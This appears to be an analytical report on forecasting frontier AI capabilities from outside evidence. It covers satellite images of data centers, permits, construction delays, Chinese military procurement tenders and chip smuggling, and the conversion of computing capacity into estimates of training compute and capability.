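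The database also covered only an estimated 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together make up a significant share. The cooling model doesn't work at all for some large buildings. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside, but one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

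The share of the world's computing capacity that the database covers has risen quickly, from 26 percent in March 2026. Because this is a share, much of the increase must come from the researchers finding more sites. An analyst who treated growth in the database as growth in the world's capacity would overestimate how fast that capacity grew.

### Checking announcements and permits against images

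Two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compare what companies said, or had permission to do, with what was on the ground. In the first, Khazna Data Centers announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and that the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a marked-out perimeter, which supports the claim that Khazna had broken ground.

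On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its April update gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, more than a year after the original opening date. A forecaster could have predicted most of that delay without any images, from the usual time between concept and commissioning, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at 18 to 30 months. Counted from the announcement, that gives an opening between April 2026 and April 2027.

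The permits for Colossus 1 in Memphis understated the number of gas turbines on site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SpaceXAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

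The turbines matter for estimating capacity because the grid connection was too small for the chips. In May 2025 the local utility disclosed that it was supplying 150 megawatts and expected to add 150 more that fall. Epoch AI had already credited the site with 200,000 H100-equivalents by that February. At 1,450 watts each, that many H100s need 290 megawatts, and the turbines presumably provided much of the difference. An analyst who relied on the utility's figure alone would have underestimated Colossus's capacity by about half.

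Even so, the utility's figures were more precise than the estimate from cooling equipment, which ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts. The images were more helpful once an analyst combined them with the utility's documents. In 2024 the utility had labeled a planned substation as 150 megawatts. When a second substation of about the same size later appeared in images, an analyst could infer that it would also supply 150 megawatts, and the utility's plans confirmed this.

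### Construction times and delays

Estimates of how long a data center takes to build vary partly because they start from different points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, based on a report by the data company Sightline Climate. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the giant campuses Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that delivery can take more than four years from the purchase of the land.

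Many projects also miss their dates. In April 2026 news sites reported that nearly 40 percent of US data center projects due that year might be late. Delfineo (2026), in a summary, attributes the finding to a *Financial Times* article by Rafe Rosner-Uddin, Martha Muir, Nassos Stylianou and Aditi Bhandari. The reporters used satellite images from the analytics company SynMax to measure each builder's progress in clearing land and laying foundations. They checked this against public statements and against permit documents collected by IIR Energy, an industry research group. They counted a project as late if it was likely to miss its completion date by more than three months.

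Some news coverage overstated the finding. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* kept the original wording, that the projects were "at risk". Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026) presented the risk as a certainty, and its text changed 40 percent to "almost half". The companies denied that they were behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax also estimated that builders had not yet started on more than 60 percent of the projects due in 2027. At typical build times, a project that broke ground in mid-2026 could still open in 2027, so that estimate is less alarming than it sounds.

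Bloomberg reported a separate claim, based on Sightline's data, that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts in the United States that year and found only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the 12 gigawatts included projects that were never likely to open in 2026. For example, one developer had announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

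SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, and outsiders can't check its figures. But its objection is sound, because the share of projects counted as late depends heavily on which announcements the analyst believed. The same caution applies to the finding by the research firm Data Center Watch, cited by Fortune (2026), that companies delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

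For early warning, delays at particular sites matter more than the national percentage. The builder Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including capacity in Denton, Texas. An image from October 29 shows several Denton buildings without any cooling units, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis warned its clients that the deadline would slip. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had 40,000 H100-equivalents at the end of December and 130,000 in late February. The image thus gave about two months' notice that much of the capacity would be late.

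Permit records can reveal a delay before there is anything to photograph. On June 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver a Stargate campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029, based on the permit records for the campus's own gas-fired power supply. The developer had applied for two plants, each limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March they postponed their decision to July and ordered a public hearing.

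In April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also need gas, which was supposed to come through a single new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. It is too early to know whether 2029 is right, but anyone following the filings had good reason to doubt Oracle's date when the company gave it in June.

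### What images reveal about a Chinese site

Analysts of Chinese data centers have fewer public documents, so they rely more on satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone, which left four buildings that looked complete, with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

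To decide which buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored smears on the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. The second building was not yet at full capacity on March 5, 2026, but was operational on May 12, so the images date its start only to within about two months. The best evidence for the fourth building was a local government notice announcing its completion filing in September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers.

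The estimate also corrects for unused racks, which satellite images cannot show. Reports put the share of racks in use in the Horinger area at about 76 percent, which reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217. The three buildings in operation account for 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's sales and found that the site would have used about 11 percent of all Ascend 910C chips available by then, which they consider plausible.

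The upper end of that range is almost four times the lower end. For the sites that have held the world record, the ratio is about 1.7, although that is an 80 percent range and so would be narrower anyway. Power is also a poor basis for comparing the two countries, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's. With Nvidia's GB200s, 170 megawatts would support about 206,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as at Horinger.

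SpaceX's Colossus 2 has a computing capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times Horinger's. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach this size in July, and this short-range forecast appears to have been right, at least about the size.

Identifying who owns the chips can be harder than estimating how many there are. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger, but lists the chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance. A warning that linked this site to a particular Chinese developer would be just as uncertain.

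### Who uses the chips, and for what

A building's user can be uncertain in the United States too, because the rental agreement is often secret. Even when the user is public, it can change. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every entry, even those for 2024, well before Anthropic rented the site. The dataset evidently records the latest user. Someone testing old forecasts against it could wrongly credit Anthropic with the chips that SpaceXAI was using at the time.

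Satellite images don't show what a site is for either. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. According to people familiar with the project, the company intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them (TechNode, 2026, citing Bloomberg). A training site could look the same in a satellite image, with the same building and cooling towers.

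Sharper thermal images would help show whether a building is running, but not what it is computing. SatVu, a British company, launched a thermal imaging satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough to pick out hot roofs and cooling equipment. Capacity alone doesn't show how heavily a site is being used, since Epoch AI reports that average power consumption at the sites in its database is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

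The largest training run can also be smaller or larger than the capacity of the largest site suggests. A company may divide a campus among several jobs, or it may link several campuses into one training cluster. Epoch AI describes linking as uncommon so far and demonstrated only below the frontier scale, but a developer that managed it could train on more chips than any single site contains.

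## Government and military tenders

Public bodies often have to publish what they want to buy so that suppliers can compete for the contract. A tender for a computing center may therefore list the chip model, which satellite images can't show, as well as the number of chips and the delivery date. Analysts would otherwise have to estimate these details. Much of the research on AI tenders covers China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which publishes a surprising amount about what it buys. Tenders are less useful for early warning of frontier AI because the companies that build frontier models are mostly private and don't buy their chips this way.

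### From request to delivery

A public purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, in which the buyer describes what it needs and invites bids. The buyer then picks a supplier and publishes an award notice. If it believes only one supplier can do the job, it can skip the competition and publish a sole-source notice.

Requests contain the most technical detail, while award notices are better evidence about suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined PLA award notices. Each notice named the product and the winner, about three-quarters gave the price, and most also listed up to three bidders.

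A tender request or contract award does not prove that anything was delivered. The supplier may fail to find the chips, or the buyer may cancel the project, without any change to the original notice.

### How researchers build a dataset

The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day (Cheung and Lau, 2025, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*), so researchers need a way to filter them. McFaul and colleagues found candidates by searching for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then sorted the candidates once by applying longer keyword lists to the project titles, and once with an OpenAI language model that compared each notice with a written definition of "AI-related". They accepted the result if the two methods agreed, and otherwise had a person read the notice and decide.

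The researchers also had to credit subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, so that a large conglomerate would not look like many small suppliers. The notices named 1,747 winners, of which 439 had won at least twice. After the researchers grouped the subsidiaries, 338 repeat winners remained.

The choice of keywords strongly affects what is in the dataset. "Server", "software" and "data" counted as AI terms in a title. "Construction" and "equipment" counted against a notice, although either could easily appear in the title of a contract for a computing center. Human review corrected such errors only where the language model disagreed with the keywords. The definition also included drones, virtual reality and data labeling, most of which have no bearing on whether a much stronger general-purpose model is coming.

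Buyers don't always name the product they want. Live in the Future describes an April 2026 investigation by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, into tenders from Chinese universities. The tenders asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, a specification that matched Nvidia's H200 but no Chinese chip in production. They would have turned up in a search for the memory size but not in one for "Nvidia".

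### What the Chinese military buys

CSET's first large study of these records is now mostly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy selected 343 AI-related equipment contracts from more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven kinds of use and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010.

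CSET put the AI share of public PLA contracts at 1.9 percent for April to November 2020. The 343 AI contracts are 1.9 percent of about 18,000, so CSET evidently left most of the 66,000 records out of the total it used for that percentage. As a share of all 66,000 records, they are only 0.5 percent. Comparisons of AI's share of military purchasing across years therefore need totals that count the same kind of record.

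The 2025 study covers a much larger set, 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, with 1,560 winning organizations. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. State-owned companies and defense-linked research institutes still accounted for 11 of the top 15 suppliers.

McFaul and colleagues compare May to December of each year because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or 20 percent, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent. The contracts' value rose by 12.5 percent. The world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year at the time, so an analyst could not have inferred the pace of frontier development from the pace of PLA purchasing.

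The sums are also tiny by frontier AI standards. The 2,090 notices that included a price total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs more than twice the two-year total every month.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. They used a language model to translate the requests and then read a large subset themselves. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of material for making deepfakes, with sources in at least ten languages. Many others concerned submarine detection.

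Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting. They chose not to count requests by technique or military task because many were too vague or covered several at once. The study is therefore a good guide to what the PLA wants to try, but it lacks the monthly counts by task that an analyst would need to spot an unusual surge.

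The two datasets contain more than three requests for every award notice. The studies don't match individual requests to awards, so the share of the PLA's requests that led to a purchase is unknown. The PLA may have cancelled some projects, reissued some requests and kept some awards secret.

### Tenders that name DeepSeek or Huawei

Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, which builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips. But Cheung and Lau say the PLA is at an early stage of adopting DeepSeek, and they cite some military researchers who doubt that the models are reliable enough for combat.

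Reuters did its own review of research papers, patents and procurement records, in a report that BusinessWorld republished. It found a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's competing model. Reuters also found demand for Huawei chips, but it couldn't verify Jamestown's claim that the PLA was relying more on contractors that use only domestic hardware. Any such shift seems to have been incomplete, since over two years researchers at military-linked universities filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend.

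These tenders came too late to give early warning of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In March a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a cybersecurity training system that had to work with DeepSeek, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system for translation and flight path analysis.

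The PLA's hardware orders don't suggest that it was training a competitor to these models. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested 16 H100s for research using existing DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt a moderately sized model, but far too few to train a frontier model.

A future surge in tenders that name DeepSeek would mostly show that the PLA finds a released model useful. It could follow any popular release, whether or not a stronger model is coming soon, so its likelihood ratio for a capability jump is probably near one.

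### Why US contract searches undercount AI

US federal data has some of the same problems. CSET worked with the data company Govini and found 806 federal contracts that explicitly mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, worth $536 million since 2005. The total is almost the same as for the Chinese award notices only by coincidence, since the American figure covers about 18 years and uses a much narrower definition.

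The search misses contracts in which AI is only one part of a larger service or doesn't appear in the description. Agencies can also get AI tools through general cloud platforms. Another 827 contracts mention Microsoft's Azure, which includes machine learning services. Because any contractor can use Azure to do its work, a search for Microsoft as the supplier would miss some of the government's use of Microsoft's technology. The Defense Department shared a single cloud contract among Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. It is worth up to $9 billion, almost 17 times the value of the 806 contracts, although much of it may have nothing to do with AI.

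Missing prices can distort comparisons even when a search finds the relevant contracts. The AI company DataRobot had 54 federal contracts, twice as many with the Defense Department as with the Department of Homeland Security. Yet Homeland Security's disclosed spending was seven times higher, partly because the Defense Department was more likely to leave out the amount. An analyst who looked only at the dollar figures could easily misidentify DataRobot's main customer.

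More than half of the $536 million was spent in 2022, the year before OpenAI released GPT-4. The spending is evidence that agencies were interested in AI, not an early warning of GPT-4. The largest recipient since 2005 was ECS Federal, a technology services company that had no part in building GPT-4, and the spending would probably have been much the same if GPT-4 had been a disappointment.

### Did the chips in the tenders arrive?

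Tenders for Chinese computing centers come closer to what an early warning needs, because some include chip numbers and dates. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, republished as LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, describes several:

| Place | Document | Planned chips | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binhai, Jiangsu | Tender, July 2025 | 384 H200s | End of 2025 |
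| Xiaogan, Hubei | Regulatory filing, October 2025 | 128 servers with H200s | March 2026 |
| Urumqi, Xinjiang | Tender, June 2025 | Over 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming chips and 4,500 Huawei servers | Not reported |

The Binhai and Xiaogan documents gave about five months' notice, roughly as much as a finished roof in a satellite image gives. Both projects are small. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, Xiaogan would have 1,024 H200s, each about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. The Urumqi plan called for 20,000 petaflops (2 × 10^19 FLOP per second), equivalent to about 20,000 H100s if the planners measured speed at the precision common in training.

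The largest such plan became public in July 2025. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for about three dozen data centers in western China. The developers wanted to install more than 115,000 H100s and H200s, which the United States had barred Nvidia from selling to China. They planned to put about 80,500 of them at one site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That would have given the site almost exactly the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus in late 2026.

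There were good reasons at the time to doubt that China would deploy the planned 115,000 Nvidia GPUs. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that local governments had approved 39 projects, but Bloomberg could confirm only seven that were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing. US officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in total. People familiar with the black market doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000.

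The estimate of 25,000 may have been too low, since smugglers reportedly moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, or about 100,000 at $30,000 each. But operating sites seem, from what is known, to use Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, which is larger than the planned Yiwu site, uses Huawei's Ascend 910C. In Qinghai, the other province in Bloomberg's analysis, China Unicom was deploying domestic chips, according to TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*. Most of the 115,000 Nvidia chips probably never arrived at the planned sites. A forecaster who had added them to China's computing capacity would have counted chips that the developers had no clear way to get.

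Smaller orders are easier to fill. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the corporate data company WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. The largest contract, at about $55 million, is for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. Even if all of that money went to H100s at $30,000 each, it would buy only about 1,800. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about a thousand times as much computing capacity as those chips would provide.

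Plans are a poor guide to working capacity, even for projects that don't depend on smuggled chips. Reuters found that state investment in Chinese computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, while cancellations rose from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). In Inner Mongolia, operating projects made up only 7.46 percent of planned investment in computing by May 2026 (Trivium China, 2026). Many of the others may not be due yet, but counting them all would overestimate current capacity more than tenfold. Utilization at some finished centers is as low as 20 to 30 percent, according to Developing Telecoms.

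### What tenders can foretell

A military tender rarely precedes a frontier advance because the military doesn't build the model. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government develop China's most capable models. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes an article by the same researchers and Emelia Probasco, who argue that the PLA experiments with the technology it has instead of waiting for breakthroughs. The PLA's tenders therefore measure adoption, which doesn't raise the highest score on the ECI. Adoption can still be dangerous, since an older model that helps direct a drone swarm may do more harm than a stronger one that drafts emails.

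This would change if a government decided to build a frontier model itself. It would need a large computing center, and the tenders for it could reveal the project's size and date before any building was visible. The Yiwu plan gives an idea of what such a notice might look like. But a government seeking an advantage over its competitors would have strong reasons to keep the project secret, so the lack of a public tender would be weak evidence that no such project existed.

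Tenders are more useful as advance notice of military uses. When the PLA asks for a prototype within six months, outsiders can learn in advance what it plans to test. But a tender doesn't mean that a working system exists. In November 2024, for example, the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had supplied them.

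Requests for restricted chips can also reveal a shortage. WireScreen cites failed tenders as evidence that US export controls created real obstacles for Chinese buyers. Cheung concludes in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds* that the controls were a meaningful constraint until January 2026. A shortage among universities and military units makes it somewhat less likely that Chinese developers have plenty of the same chips, but a large company may have better suppliers. Buyers can also rent access to chips they can't import. One PLA logistics unit signed a 20-million-yuan agreement for computing time, which lets it use restricted chips in a commercial data center.

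None of the CSET studies of the PLA includes classified purchases, which could account for most of the spending. In 2021 CSET estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The award notices from 2023 and 2024 that list a price add up to about $270 million a year. The two figures use different methods and definitions, but the gap suggests that the public notices cover only a small part of the total.

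The missing purchases are unlikely to be a random sample. Probasco and colleagues noticed that requests related to targeting in space were shorter and less detailed, and none of the requests they studied is still online. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only work. A successful project may therefore disappear from the public record just as it starts to grow. A sharp fall in AI tenders next year could mean that the PLA had lost interest in the technology or that it had moved its best projects to secret contracts.

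## From computing capacity to a dated capability forecast

At best, sales figures, contracts, permits, images and tenders show how much computing capacity a developer will have at a site, and from roughly which month. To forecast a model's capabilities from that, an analyst also has to estimate how much compute the developer will use to train the model, and then how capable a model trained with that much compute is likely to be.

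### From capacity to training compute

The first step is a multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

An H100 is rated at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second for calculations with 8-bit numbers. At 30 percent utilization, meaning 30 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but halve the chip's speed, the same run would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

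An outside analyst rarely knows any of these inputs exactly. The table varies three of them and keeps the precision and utilization fixed.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site capacity (H100-equivalents) | 71,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| Share of the site used for the run | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

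The highest result is about 24 times the lowest. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so most runs would fall well inside that range. Better satellite images would narrow the range by at most a factor of two, because they would only improve the estimate of site capacity, which varies by a factor of 1.4 either way. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips would still have a 12-fold range, because the rest depends on how the developer chooses to use them.

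The range is narrower for a model that is already public, but still wide. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a training run of 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 16-bit precision and 30 percent utilization, those figures imply between 9 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

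Utilization also depends on the kind of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it practices tasks and learns from its successes. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, with an appendix that goes as low as 1 percent for the latter. The reinforcement learning figures are lower because the model spends much of that time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. As developers shift toward reinforcement learning, the same chips deliver fewer FLOP.

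### How closely capability follows compute

Models with more training compute tend to score higher. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with more scatter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that capability estimates combining many tests also rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But Denain's trends leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimates of their compute.

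The most detailed study of the scatter is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro benchmark scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a regression that separates the effects of compute, release period and developer on a model's score from the remaining variation. Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all models, and 45 percent among models from major developers.

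Even after adjusting for compute and release period, models from the same major developer differ widely in compute efficiency, with those at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. In the regression, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Two models from the same company, released in the same period and trained with the same compute, could therefore score 50 percent and about 78 percent if their efficiency differed 41-fold.

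Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but that figure is probably too high. They calculated it by breaking down the scores of two models, the best of the first period and the best of the last. The first is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then, so the dataset evidently lacks some of the strongest early models. In the dataset, frontier compute also grows nearly 5,000-fold in about two and a half years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for the largest training runs, it would have grown closer to 50-fold. The more compute grows, the more of the improvement the regression attributes to it.

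### How fast algorithms improve

A given amount of compute also produces a better model each year, because developers find better training methods and data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the reduction in compute needed to reach the same capability. If developers need a tenth as much compute as a year earlier, progress is 10x a year. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date.

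The rate is very uncertain. A review in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter collected estimates with central values from 3x to 20x a year. The review's own best guess is 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* alone gives estimates from 1x to 50x, depending on the model family.

Part of the problem is how the rate of progress is estimated. One approach takes a capability level, finds the models that reached it with the least compute, and measures how fast the requirement fell. With only a few models at each level, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in a year. Another approach fits a statistical model to all the data at once, but this often means assuming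 that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times too high.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9x a year. That is far below Epoch AI's best guess, but the experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a frontier run, and left out reinforcement learning.

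The small scale may matter a great deal, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. In an experiment that the Epoch AI review describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the lines to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though that is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so growth in scale has little time to inflate their figures. Outside analysts compare models years apart, so growth in scale can inflate their figures more. Some of what looks to them like algorithmic progress may depend on developers continuing to buy chips, which would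 make purchasing records more informative than a simple multiplication suggests.

At these rates, a capability jump requires little extra compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. A developer would then be three months ahead of the trend with only about 2.7 times the expected effective compute. The 24-fold range in the first conversion equals about ten months of progress at this rate. It would equal about seven months if algorithms improved 50-fold a year, and about seventeen if they improved twofold.

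### Experiments, users and reinforcement learning

Developers use most of their compute for things other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released made up 9.6 percent of the research and development total, or about 7 percent of all its compute spending. The rest of the research and development money went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These figures rely partly on projections that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024.

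Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. A company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by copying what has worked for others, so one would expect it to devote a larger share to final runs. Z.ai's share doesn't fit that expectation. MiniMax's does, but it falls to about 12 percent without the company's video models.

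These are shares of about a year's spending across all of a company's machines. A developer could still devote an entire site to one run for three months and then use it for experiments, but an analyst can't assume that a new site will be used that way.

The split can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Epoch AI also reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so Anthropic may have rented Colossus 1 in May mainly to serve paying customers. Developers know their own split, and Anthropic published a snapshot of its own in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other companies published theirs every quarter, one of the largest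 sources of error in the first conversion would shrink.

Reinforcement learning can produce a large advance with very little extra computing capacity. The evidence comes partly from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 (oaoage, 2026, *Anthropic の研究*, a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article). The scores come from Anthropic's own index, so they aren't interchangeable with ECI scores.

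Epoch AI guessed that the extra training for each of OpenAI's early reasoning models, including a preview of o3, took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training its base model, presumably GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o took at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the upper end of both estimates, the extra training would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at 10 percent utilization, fewer than 20,000 H100s, about 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, could do that in 90 days. No purchasing record available to outsiders could have distinguished that training from ordinary work.

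### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that trend. It probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

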